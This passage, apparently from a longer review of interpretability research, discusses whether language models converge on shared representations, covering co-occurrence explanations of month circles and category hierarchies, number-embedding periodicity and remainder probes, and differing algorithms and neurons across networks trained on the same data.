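The time of year affects snow, harvests, school terms and holidays, and people write about all of them. The statistic behind the circle therefore reflects a variable in the world rather than an accident of a few sentences. This weakens the data reading, according to which a shared representation reveals "only" a regularity of the text. Some researchers go further and suggest that neural networks are converging on a common model of reality.

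Not everything in the vectors has such a source, as four oddities in the same experiments show:

- In the word embeddings, "May" sits off the circle because it is also a verb.
- The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which fill an unusual number of Wikipedia articles.
- Gemma's tokenizer splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors.
- The strongest pattern in Gemma's vectors for US states separates names with two tokens, such as New York, from the rest.

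The last two would probably recur in any model with a similar tokenizer, although they have nothing to do with history or geography.

Even the seasonal statistic depends on where the writers live. "Ski" appears with December in text from the northern hemisphere, but in a corpus from New Zealand it would presumably appear with July. The order of the months should still be the same in both corpora.

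### Categories from co-occurrence

The same approach works for categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) replaces distance in time with distance in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific, such as "animal", "bird" and "owl". Words closer together in WordNet co-occur more. The paper's fitted curve for a small tree of organisms gives a normalised co-occurrence of 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", which are one step apart, 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", two steps apart, and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower", four steps apart.

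If only distance matters, swapping the two branches below any category leaves the matrix unchanged. Every eigenvector can then either treat all words on the same level alike or contrast the two branches below a single category. Nava and Wyart proved that the main contrasts come in order from coarse to fine. In the organism tree, the first separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

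The researchers tested this on thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. The leading eigenvectors matched the prediction much better with the original labels than with shuffled ones. This was true of word2vec embeddings and of Gemma 2B's output vectors, which the model uses in its last step to score each possible token.

Park and colleagues had earlier explained part of this geometry by its usefulness. They found that the step from "animal" to "bird" is nearly at right angles to the "animal" direction, which would let a model change a bird into a fish without making it less of an animal. Vectors calculated from co-occurrence alone have nearly the same angles. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

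The second half of that sentence goes beyond their evidence. They have shown that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, but not that it did so in Gemma. Their result does mean that the geometry doesn't prove there is a special mechanism for hierarchies. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies when semantic geometry emerges without co-occurrence statistics, so co-occurrence may not be the only thing that can produce it.

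### What word counts leave out

Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the vectors of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis on the same names but replaced Llama-2's vector for each name with the average of the fixed vectors for its words. Probes on these averages explained 50–59% of the variation in places' coordinates, compared with 88–91% for Llama-2. They explained 42–57% of the variation in year of death.

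The transformers' advantage came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, every kind of vector ordered the items poorly. Much of the advantage also came from identifying which place or person a name refers to, which an average of word vectors can't do. When Barenholtz used fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, they matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. Word associations therefore account for most of what these probes recover, once the name has been matched to the right place or person.

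The theory doesn't cover how a model uses context to work out which meaning of a word applies. The proofs by Karkada and colleagues and by Nava and Wyart apply to word embeddings, and both papers name context as a gap. For example, when Gemma reads "May" alone, the word's vector stays off the circle through every layer. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the vector moves towards its place on the circle from layer to layer. Word counts predict the vector's final position but not how the model moves it there.

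A circular arrangement of vectors can also make a model seem to represent more than it does. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the space between two days means anything in the similar ring that weekdays form, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. If the ring represented continuous time, the vector for late Monday should lie well on the way to Tuesday's. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but stating a clock time moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases with no bearing on time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the vector along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text, the vectors fell into seven clusters with empty space between them.

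This is compatible with the co-occurrence theory, which assigns positions only to words, and no word falls between Monday and Tuesday. When Karkada and colleagues treated each calendar date as a single word, the 365 dates did fill in the yearly loop. Finding a circle also doesn't show how a model calculates with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, which also arranges months in a circle, works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition.

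### Do models share the text's mistakes?

Text differs from the world in systematic ways, partly because people leave out the obvious. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", although models that combine images and text still handle such colours because they can learn "yellow" from other objects. A mistake repeated in many documents would be harder for a model to avoid. The model would still learn it after a few sentences were deleted, just as it still learns the seasons, so that test can't distinguish widely known facts from widely repeated errors. Better evidence would come from cases in which the text is wrong and separate models are wrong in the same way.

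Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, claims to have found such cases. Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 items, usually because they credited a script with a property that it lacks according to the answer key, most often religious use. If the models had made errors independently at their overall rates, all four would have been wrong on only about five items, so the agreement is more than luck. Fukui blames stereotypes in the web text that all four models learned from, but the design can't show that the text caused the agreement.

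One weakness is the answer key, which Fukui compiled with a language model's help. Religious use accounts for 75 of the 172 items, and Fukui concedes that another coder could justifiably have answered yes for Mongolian and Manchu, because scribes copied Buddhist sutras in both. Under the key, it is also an error to say that Arabic and hiragana use diacritics, although Arabic can mark short vowels with signs above and below the letters, and hiragana turns "ka" into "ga" with two small strokes. The models may agree on items like these because their answers are correct.

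The main statistic has a separate flaw, which is that it subtracts the same numbers from every model's results and so makes the models look alike. Fukui reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between the models' error patterns across the ten questions, after subtracting an expected error rate that differs between questions but is the same for all four models. Suppose the expected rates for two questions are 10% and 80%. One model errs on 15% of the items for the first question and 20% for the second, and another model does the reverse. After the subtraction, the first model scores +5 and −60 and the other scores +10 and −65, so their scores correlate perfectly even though their raw error rates run in opposite directions. Fukui notes that the raw error rates agree less. Fukui also repeated the analysis without the religion question, but this doesn't help because it uses the same subtraction.

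Multiple-choice tests give firmer evidence that models make the same mistakes, since two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one public leaderboard and 60% on another, at least about double the baseline. More accurate models agreed more often, and so did models from the same company.

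The questions, rather than the training text, could still be the cause. On a test of Colombian law, failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) notes that this option was often an attractive one. An attractive wrong answer may mislead human candidates too, whatever they have read. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. When Ali counted only questions that a model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, a marginal excess remained, which he traced to that same model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

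To show that the training text caused a shared mistake, researchers would have to find the mistake in the text, correct it, and confirm that a model trained on the corrected text no longer makes it.

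## Do models that look alike inside compute the same thing?

Models that look alike inside don't necessarily compute the same thing. Language models' vectors for the numbers from 0 to 999 share a periodic pattern that looks like the beginnings of arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in older word embeddings, in a network whose number vectors don't separate odd from even, and in a plain tally of how often each number occurs in text. Only some systems also represent numbers so that a simple classifier can recover their remainders after division, which requires both suitable training data and a suitable network.

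### Peaks at 2, 5 and 10

Meta's Llama 3 has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so it receives 437 as a single token, not as three digits. Its vectors for 437 and 447 start out random, so it can only learn from its training text that both numbers end in 7.

Researchers look for such signs by putting the thousand vectors in numerical order and applying a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. Period 2 is the simplest case:

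power at period 2 = |sum of the vectors for even numbers − sum of the vectors for odd numbers|² / *N*

Here *N* is the number of vectors. For a longer period *T*, the formula replaces the alternating plus and minus signs with a wave that completes one cycle every *T* numbers. A peak is a period with clearly more power than neighboring periods.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, other language models such as Mamba, and the word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same peaks appeared when the researchers used no model and assigned each number its frequency in the training text.

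People's preference for round numbers would explain this. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted 1.7 million numbers in a large collection of British English. The number 100 occurred 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. In their statistical model of numbers up to a million, a multiple of ten is about twelve times as frequent as other numbers of similar size, and especially round ones such as 200 are more frequent still. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, had already found that roundness affects frequency in Dutch, German and French as well as English. A surplus at every tenth number is enough to produce all three peaks, because a spike that repeats every ten numbers contains waves of period 10, 5 and 2.

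The pattern had earlier looked like good evidence for the learning reading. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked the frequencies by strength in eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and the top 63 were the same in every model. They called the representations "almost perfectly universal" and suggested that a close match could be a consequence of architecture and optimisation. The agreement is perfect partly because they chose 63 as the largest number at which all the models still agreed. A bigger problem is that if a tally of numbers in text is enough to produce the three main peaks, finding those peaks in another model reveals little about how it learns. Whether a tally would also match the rest of the 63 is an open question.

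### The same peak with and without a readable remainder

A peak at period 2 means that odd and even numbers differ on average, but you may still be unable to tell whether a particular number is odd. Fu and colleagues prove this with a construction that already works for six numbers and vectors with a single coordinate. Write each number *n* from 0 to 5 as *n* = *r* + 2*m*, where *r* is the remainder after division by 2 and *m* is how many whole twos fit into *n*. Then set

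*e* = *r* + *B* × *m*

and compare two values of *B*:

| *n* | *r* | *m* | *e* when *B* = 0.1 | *e* when *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |

When *B* is 0.1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.2 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.2, so a cut at 0.6 separates them. When *B* is 1, the even numbers lie at 0, 1 and 2 and the odd ones at 1, 2 and 3. A single cut can then classify at most four of the six correctly, compared with three on average for guessing.

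The power at period 2 is 1.5 in both cases. With *B* = 0.1, the even values add up to 0.3 and the odd ones to 3.3. With *B* = 1, the sums are 3 and 6. The difference is −3 both times, and squaring it and dividing by six gives 1.5. *B* has no effect because *m* takes the values 0, 1 and 2 among both the even and the odd numbers.

The same thing happens with other remainders. The power at period *T* and at the shorter periods that fit into it a whole number of times measures how far apart the averages of the remainder groups are. It doesn't measure how widely, or in which directions, the members of each group scatter around their average. In a larger version of the example, with a thousand numbers and ten remainders, Fu and colleagues increased *B* until the accuracy of the best linear classifier fell from near-perfect to about 11%, where guessing gives 10%. They also prove that the power can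 be arbitrarily large while the accuracy of every linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance.

The theorem's converse, that no linear probe can do better than chance without any such power, is slightly too strong. Suppose the even numbers have the values −2, 1 and 1 and the odd ones 2, −1 and −1. Both groups average 0, so there is no power at period 2, yet a cut at 0 classifies four of the six numbers correctly. A linear probe still can't separate the groups perfectly unless their averages differ.

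Having power at a period also doesn't guarantee a visible peak there. Increasing *B* adds power at other periods, so the peak at period 2 stands out less. If *B* is 2 in the six-number example, *e* is just *n*, an ordinary number line. The power at period 2 is still 1.5, but period 3 now has a power of 2, so period 2 is no longer a peak. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a real network can have a prominent peak and no readable remainders, and Fu and colleagues had to train some networks to find out.

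### Which networks learn remainders

They trained several kinds of network, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text with the Llama 3 tokenizer. They then fitted a linear probe to predict a number's remainder from its embedding and tested it on numbers that it hadn't seen. They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

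A κ of 0% means the probe does no better than chance, and 100% means it is always right. At modulus 10, where the remainder is the last digit, a κ of 85% means the probe gets about 87% of numbers right.

| System | κ at modulus 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |
| word2vec | 29 |
| Weighted co-occurrence counts | 27 |
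| LSTM | near 0 |
| Frequency of each number | near 0 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent networks, and the LSTM is a recurrent design from 1997. All eight systems have the peaks.

The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer, but a standard measure of how well the remainder groups separate is about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM. Its vectors vary so much within each group that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues note that its spectrum closely resembles the spectrum of the raw number frequencies, so its number vectors may encode little more than how common each number is. These models also use the same vector to score the number as a possible next token, so even a model that learns poorly can improve its predictions by storing the number's frequency there.

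Transformers use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, at every layer. Giving the LSTM these connections raised its κ from chance to 85 at modulus 2 and 39 at modulus 10. Cutting it from twelve layers to four had not helped. Residual connections need no extra weights, so the improvement doesn't come from a larger network, although the LSTM did have fewer parameters (232 million) than the other models. Much of the gap between the LSTM and the transformer is therefore explained by residual connections, which are separate from attention.

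Changing the optimiser also changed the scores, though the spectra stayed nearly identical. The first three scores in the table come from training with Muon, a recent method. With the more common AdamW, the transformer's score fell to 72 and Gated DeltaNet's to 70, while Mamba-2's rose to 80 and became the highest of the three.

The frequencies' failure at modulus 10 is less informative than the LSTM's, because they give the probe only one value per number. A linear classifier can separate ten groups on a line only if each group occupies its own interval. Separating odd from even numbers would take only one cutoff, but the frequencies did no better than chance on that task either.

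In eight published models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, probes for moduli 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. Results varied much more for remainders that have little to do with decimal notation. At modulus 3, κ was at chance for GPT-2 but above 98 for Mamba-2.8B, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3. At modulus 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, with a κ of 84. A researcher who examined only the smaller models might conclude that language models don't represent remainders after division by 7.

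### Changing the numbers in the text

To find out what the transformer learns remainders from, Fu and colleagues kept the network and optimiser fixed and changed the numbers in the training text. In one run, they left the words in place but replaced the numbers in each passage with a series of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, in their original order. A recipe might now give an oven temperature of 747 degrees. The numbers still followed one another as they do in real text, but they were unrelated to the words around them. In another run, the researchers replaced every number with a random draw from the overall frequencies. The number 100 remained as common as before, but the nearby words and numbers no longer helped predict where it would appear.

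Other runs did not change the text but restricted how much of it the network could use at once. Some limited the context to a few tokens, and others limited how many numbers the network could use together.

| Change | κ at modulus 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers together | 53.0 |
| One number at a time | 45.0 |
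| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled | chance |

The transformer learns remainders from several sources. With one number at a time, it can learn only from the accompanying words, which help because prices and percentages, for instance, favour particular last digits. It still scores 45, more than word2vec. With swapped numbers, it can learn only from how numbers follow each other, and it scores 28.8, or about 36% correct. It needs both sources to approach its full score.

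The peaks hardly changed in any of these runs, even when the numbers were drawn at random, so the number frequencies alone are enough to produce them. The experiments don't show that those frequencies are necessary, because no run made 437 as common as 100. Making all numbers equally common might not remove the peaks from a model that had learned to separate the remainders well, because perfect separation would produce some power at these periods whatever the number frequencies were. It should remove them from the LSTM if that network really does record little besides number frequencies.

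To test whether the difference matters in practice, Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the original transformer and the one trained on resampled numbers to add numbers of up to six or nine digits. The original learned much faster. This doesn't isolate the effect of readable remainders, because resampling also prevents a model from learning anything else that text could teach it about numbers, including their size.

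### Learning remainders from addition

Training only on sums can also make remainders readable. Fu and colleagues trained four transformers of the same size from scratch on sums, using two optimisers and two random seeds for each. When the numbers had up to nine digits, all four models had the peaks, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

The reason lies in how the tokenizer splits long numbers. Take 437,912 + 205,388 = 643,300. The tokenizer cuts each number into blocks of three digits, so the model has to produce the tokens 643 and 300. The last block comes from 912 + 388 = 1,300, of which the model writes 300 and carries 1. Each block of the answer is

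answer block = (first block + second block + carry) mod 1,000

Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, the remainders after dividing by them help narrow down the answer. For example, 912 and 388 are both even, so the last block of their sum must be even.

The outcome was different when every number and every sum fit in a single token. These sums never exceed 999, so they don't wrap around, and addition modulo 1,000 gives the same answers as addition modulo 1,111. The models trained with Muon had peaks at unrelated periods. With AdamW, only one of the two seeds produced a model that could do sums it hadn't seen. The probes stayed near chance throughout.

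Single-token sums are also a much smaller task, with only about half a million examples, but a further experiment makes it unlikely that size was the cause. On the same task, six-digit addition, a tokenizer that split numbers into three-digit blocks produced the peaks and readable remainders, but one that gave most six-digit numbers their own token produced neither.

The number base determines which remainders a model learns. Addition in base 15 gave perfect probes for moduli 3, 5 and 15, while addition in base 16 gave no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues explain this by saying that a remainder modulo 10 splits into two independent problems, modulo 2 and modulo 5, whereas 16 is a power of one prime, so a remainder modulo 16 doesn't split this way. That is plausible, but it has been tested on only three bases. If it is right, addition in base 9 should also give no readable remainders,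 while addition in base 12 should give some.

Fu and colleagues borrow the term "convergent evolution" for these results from biology, where it describes unrelated animals developing similar traits, such as the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses. The web summary of *Convergent Evolution* applies the term to both the peaks and the readable remainders, and attributes both to shared constraints. The term fits the remainders better, because networks trained on web pages and networks trained on sums each have to build them, and do so from different data. The peaks are already present in the text before any network learns from it.

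### From a readable remainder to arithmetic

A successful probe doesn't show how a model does arithmetic. Most of Fu and colleagues' probes are applied to the embedding, so they show what information a network can use in the calculation, which happens in later layers.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that models use the pattern in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They built a probe out of waves of different periods, and it recovered the exact value of nearly every number from the embeddings of most models they tried. In the smallest Llama 3 model, it failed on four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern of the rest, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The improvement suggests that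 later layers rely on the pattern, although four numbers are a small sample.

When a model was about to get a calculation wrong, Štefánik and colleagues pushed its internal vector towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Because the intervention gives the model the answer, it shows that the remaining layers can use a number in this form, but not how the model would have calculated it.

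The wave-like pattern may not be necessary for accurate addition. Kadlčík and colleagues found one model, OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings hardly resemble waves, yet it made errors in only 0.05% of additions. The smallest OLMo 2 model has the pattern but got 22% of the same task wrong. Fu and colleagues don't list any OLMo model among the systems in which they found peaks, so their claim that the peaks are universal doesn't account for OLMo 2 32B.

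Even when a probe can read the inputs from a model's vectors, it may not be able to read the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that, in a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, a probe could recover the last digit of both numbers in a sum, but the last digit of the answer was nearly absent from the model's vectors. Even where training produced better representations, accuracy collapsed on numbers longer than those in the training data. Last digits could be equally readable in two models, yet one might have a general procedure for addition while the other has a collection of shortcuts that work on short numbers.

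### A pattern in the data and a structure in the network

In the two-way test, the peaks appear with every learner that Fu and colleagues tried, and even with no learner at all, because any system that registers how common each number is will pick them up from the text. Readable remainders, by contrast, need both suitable data and a suitable learner. They disappear when the numbers in the text are replaced with random draws, and also when the learner is an LSTM without residual connections.

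As with induction heads, the answer depends on which models are compared. Across transformers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, readable remainders count as data-driven convergence, because they persist when the architecture and optimiser change but disappear when the relevant statistics are removed from the data. The agreement no longer holds when the plain LSTM is included. Fu and colleagues leave open whether a similar gap exists for other periodic patterns, such as the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues derived from word counts.

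The gap matters for number vectors because the peaks in their spectra are easy to find. Someone who compared only spectra would conclude that the LSTM represents numbers the way the transformer does, even though a probe can't determine from the LSTM's vectors whether 437 is odd.

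## Does the same training data always produce the same mechanism?

Networks trained on identical examples can learn different algorithms, and networks that share an algorithm mostly implement it with different parts. This counts against the strongest version of the data reading, in which the statistics of the data alone determine the mechanism.

Two of Fu and colleagues' results already suggested that the same training data does not always produce the same mechanism. An LSTM learned no readable remainders from text on which a transformer did learn them, and only one of two networks trained from different random seeds learned to add single-token numbers. But in both cases, one network learned less than the other. A stricter test is whether networks that all learn the task do it in the same way.

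*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which networks can match. They can produce the same outputs, follow the same steps, hold the same information in their vectors, or contain individual neurons and attention heads that have the same function. Two networks may both sort words correctly, for example, but use different algorithms.

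### Two ways to follow a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track the order of three or five objects during a shuffle. The model reads a list of moves and gives the current order after each one. If three objects start as ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. The task is artificial, but many other tasks that involve a changing situation, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into the five-object version. The models learned from 900,000 sequences of 100 moves.

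A person would apply the moves one at a time. A transformer using this method needs a new layer for each move, so a model with 12 layers could follow only about a dozen moves. Li and colleagues' models instead learned one of two faster algorithms.

The *associative algorithm* combines moves before working out where any object is. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two has the same effect as a single move, whatever the starting order. The first layer can therefore combine neighbouring moves into pairs, and the second can combine pairs into fours. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

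The *parity-associative algorithm* starts by ruling out half the possible orders of the objects. Any given order takes either an even number of swaps to reach or an odd number, never both. With three objects, ABC, BCA and CAB are even, while BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. A model can find which group the answer belongs to just by counting the odd moves, and it can do this for the whole sequence in a few early layers. It then uses a doubling procedure like the one above to choose among the remaining orders, of which there are three with three objects and 60 with five.

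Li and colleagues used several methods to tell the two kinds of model apart. In models with the shortcut, a linear probe could read the parity (even or odd) from early layers, and some attention heads concentrated on the odd moves. In the other models, the probe found the parity only in the last layer or not at all, and no heads concentrated on the odd moves.

Interventions gave matching results. The researchers changed the first move of a sequence, ran the model on the changed sequence, and replaced some of the model's internal vectors with those from the original sequence. In models with the shortcut, replacing vectors at the middle layers restored part of the original answer but left the parity wrong. Li and colleagues caution that a model could pass all these tests and still do something more complicated than either algorithm.

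The two kinds of model also behaved differently on long sequences, though not on short ones. Models without the shortcut generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Models with it still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer reliably got the exact order.

### What decides between them

Architecture and initialisation had the most effect on which algorithm a model learned, and model size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Some models learned different algorithms even though their training runs differed only in the order of the training sequences.

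The cleanest comparison is between GPT-2 and Pythia models trained from random starting weights. They learned from the same kind of sequences, yet one architecture split evenly between the two algorithms and the other leaned towards the shortcut. The data allowed both algorithms, and the choice of model affected which one emerged.

The effect of pretraining on Pythia is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues count pretraining as part of the initialisation, but a pretrained Pythia model has already been trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, so its starting weights also reflect earlier data. Further experiments showed that earlier training can strongly affect which algorithm a model learns. Models with random weights always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next move in documents where certain moves tended to occur together. Training models to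 predict parity first led them to learn the shortcut, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise not have learned it. Training them first to predict random moves made no difference.

Two orderings of the same sequences have identical statistics, so no statistic of the data can explain why they lead to different algorithms. A defender of the data reading could reply that the mechanism depends on all of a model's training data and its order, but this is a much weaker claim than the original. It also doesn't explain the difference between untrained GPT-2 and Pythia models.

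The task and the transformer design together seem to have narrowed the possible mechanisms to two without determining which one a model learned. For three objects, another known method finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. A transformer could in principle use it, but Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model did.

### Clocks, pizzas and matrices

Earlier work on much smaller networks had already found more than one algorithm for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The networks usually arranged the numbers in circles but used the circles in two ways.

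On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the *Clock* algorithm adds angles: three hours after 10 is 1. The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and checks its direction. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that gives 6. For inputs *a* and *b*, the two algorithms score each candidate answer *c* as follows:

Clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

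Here *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. Both scores are normally highest when *c* is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero when the inputs are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 9 add up to 12, and 4 and 10 add up to 2, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

Pizza networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles made no errors.

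The Clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs' coordinates, which attention makes easy. A standard one-layer transformer learned Clock, while a version with constant attention learned Pizza from the same training set. When the researchers varied attention strength and network width, the learned algorithm changed abruptly from one to the other. In this case, both algorithms fit the training data, but the architecture made one easier than the other.

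*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) examined networks that learned to combine two operations, such as two rearrangements of five objects, into one. Every network examined used the same general method, but the matrices it relied on could differ from one network to another. Each network turned the two operations into matrices, multiplied them, and picked the operation whose matrix fitted the product.

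Several basic sets of matrices can be used for this, and the networks differed in which they learned. The simplest set for rearrangements is the parity from the shuffling task, which assigns +1 to even rearrangements and −1 to odd ones. Across 50 random seeds with the same architecture and data, networks most often learned two sets, typically parity and a set of 4×4 matrices. Some learned others, or more than two. The networks showed only a loose tendency to learn simpler sets, weaker than the researchers had expected.

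In all these tasks, several exact solutions work about equally well. Predicting text may leave fewer good solutions for a simple skill, such as copying a phrase, than for a complicated one. The small networks show that training data doesn't always determine the mechanism, but they can't show how often it does in language models.

### Heads and neurons

In the 36 Pythia models that Trott compared, previous-token heads formed at about the same time but not in the same places. He recorded each model's strongest attention to the previous token at 16 points in training and correlated the resulting curves. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

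These correlations are less impressive than they look, because every curve starts low, rises once and stays high. Any two curves of that shape correlate strongly unless they rise at very different times. Correlation also ignores differences in height, and Trott found that previous-token attention began rising slightly earlier in larger models and reached higher levels.

The heads' positions varied more than their timing. In the smallest models, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and there was little consistency across model sizes. All the models were trained on the same data, so the data can't have caused the differences in position, though it may or may not have caused the shared timing.

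Individual neurons are even less consistent across models. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models in each of two sizes, with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models of the same size. They averaged these four correlations and subtracted a baseline, computed by matching the neuron with random mixtures of neurons instead.

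They counted a neuron as universal if the remainder was above 0.5. Only 1.2% of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium, 4.2% in GPT-2 small, and 1.3% in Pythia-160M.

The cutoff is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and the percentage depends heavily on it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a smaller follow-up on GPT-2 small, found 11.3% of neurons above 0.4, 5.7% above 0.5 and 2.4% above 0.6. It matched one pair of models at a time instead of averaging over four, so its 5.7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.2%. It also reports that switching off the universal neurons disrupts the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others, which make up about 94% of the total. That would be remarkable, and it needs independent confirmation.

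The few neurons that recur are mostly easy to interpret. The most common type responds to one token. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other recurring neurons respond to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. The data reading would predict these neurons, because each responds to something frequent in the text that all the models share.

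Shared training data explains entropy neurons less well. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons in both sizes of GPT-2. Increasing an entropy neuron's activation barely changes which tokens the model ranks highest, but it makes the model less confident in them. The neuron adds a large amount to the final vector in a direction that hardly affects any token's score. The model then rescales the vector to a standard size, which shrinks everything else in it and makes the probabilities more even. Uncertainty about the next word comes from the text, but the model can express it this way only because its architecture includes a rescaling step.

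The general layout of neurons is also more consistent across models than the individual neurons are. In all five medium-sized GPT-2 models, neurons that raise the probability of a related group of tokens became more common from about the middle of the network. Near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumbered them. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. A researcher could expect to find this sequence in another transformer of the same kind, but could not expect most of its neurons to have close counterparts in these models.

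### Better units than neurons

Neurons may be a poor unit for comparing models. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and two models could represent the same things while spreading them over their neurons differently. Sparse autoencoders are meant to get around this problem by breaking down the vectors from one layer of a language model into features and then rebuilding them:

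strength of feature *i* = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

rebuilt vector = the sum, over all features, of strength × *d*ᵢ

Here *x* is the language model's vector, *w*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are directions the autoencoder learns for feature *i*, and *b*ᵢ is a learned offset. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt vectors and penalises the total strength of the features. The penalty makes the strength of most features zero for any given vector. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the passages where it is strongest.

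Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba in 2024, using an autoencoder for each layer that described vectors of 768 numbers with 24,576 features. They found almost no similarity between Pythia's neurons and Mamba's nearest equivalent, but more than 30% of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. For more than 60% of features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in a second Pythia model.

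The matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a feature from the fourth of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match around the eighth of Mamba's 24. Repeating the comparison with RWKV, another recurrent network, supported the same conclusion.

Two very different architectures can learn similar features from the same text, as we would expect if shared data causes convergence. But the more complex features matched less closely. Their correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, sometimes because two features responded to the same theme but most strongly in different passages. The autoencoders may also have missed some features, and those could differ more between the models.

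### The same lookup in a different place

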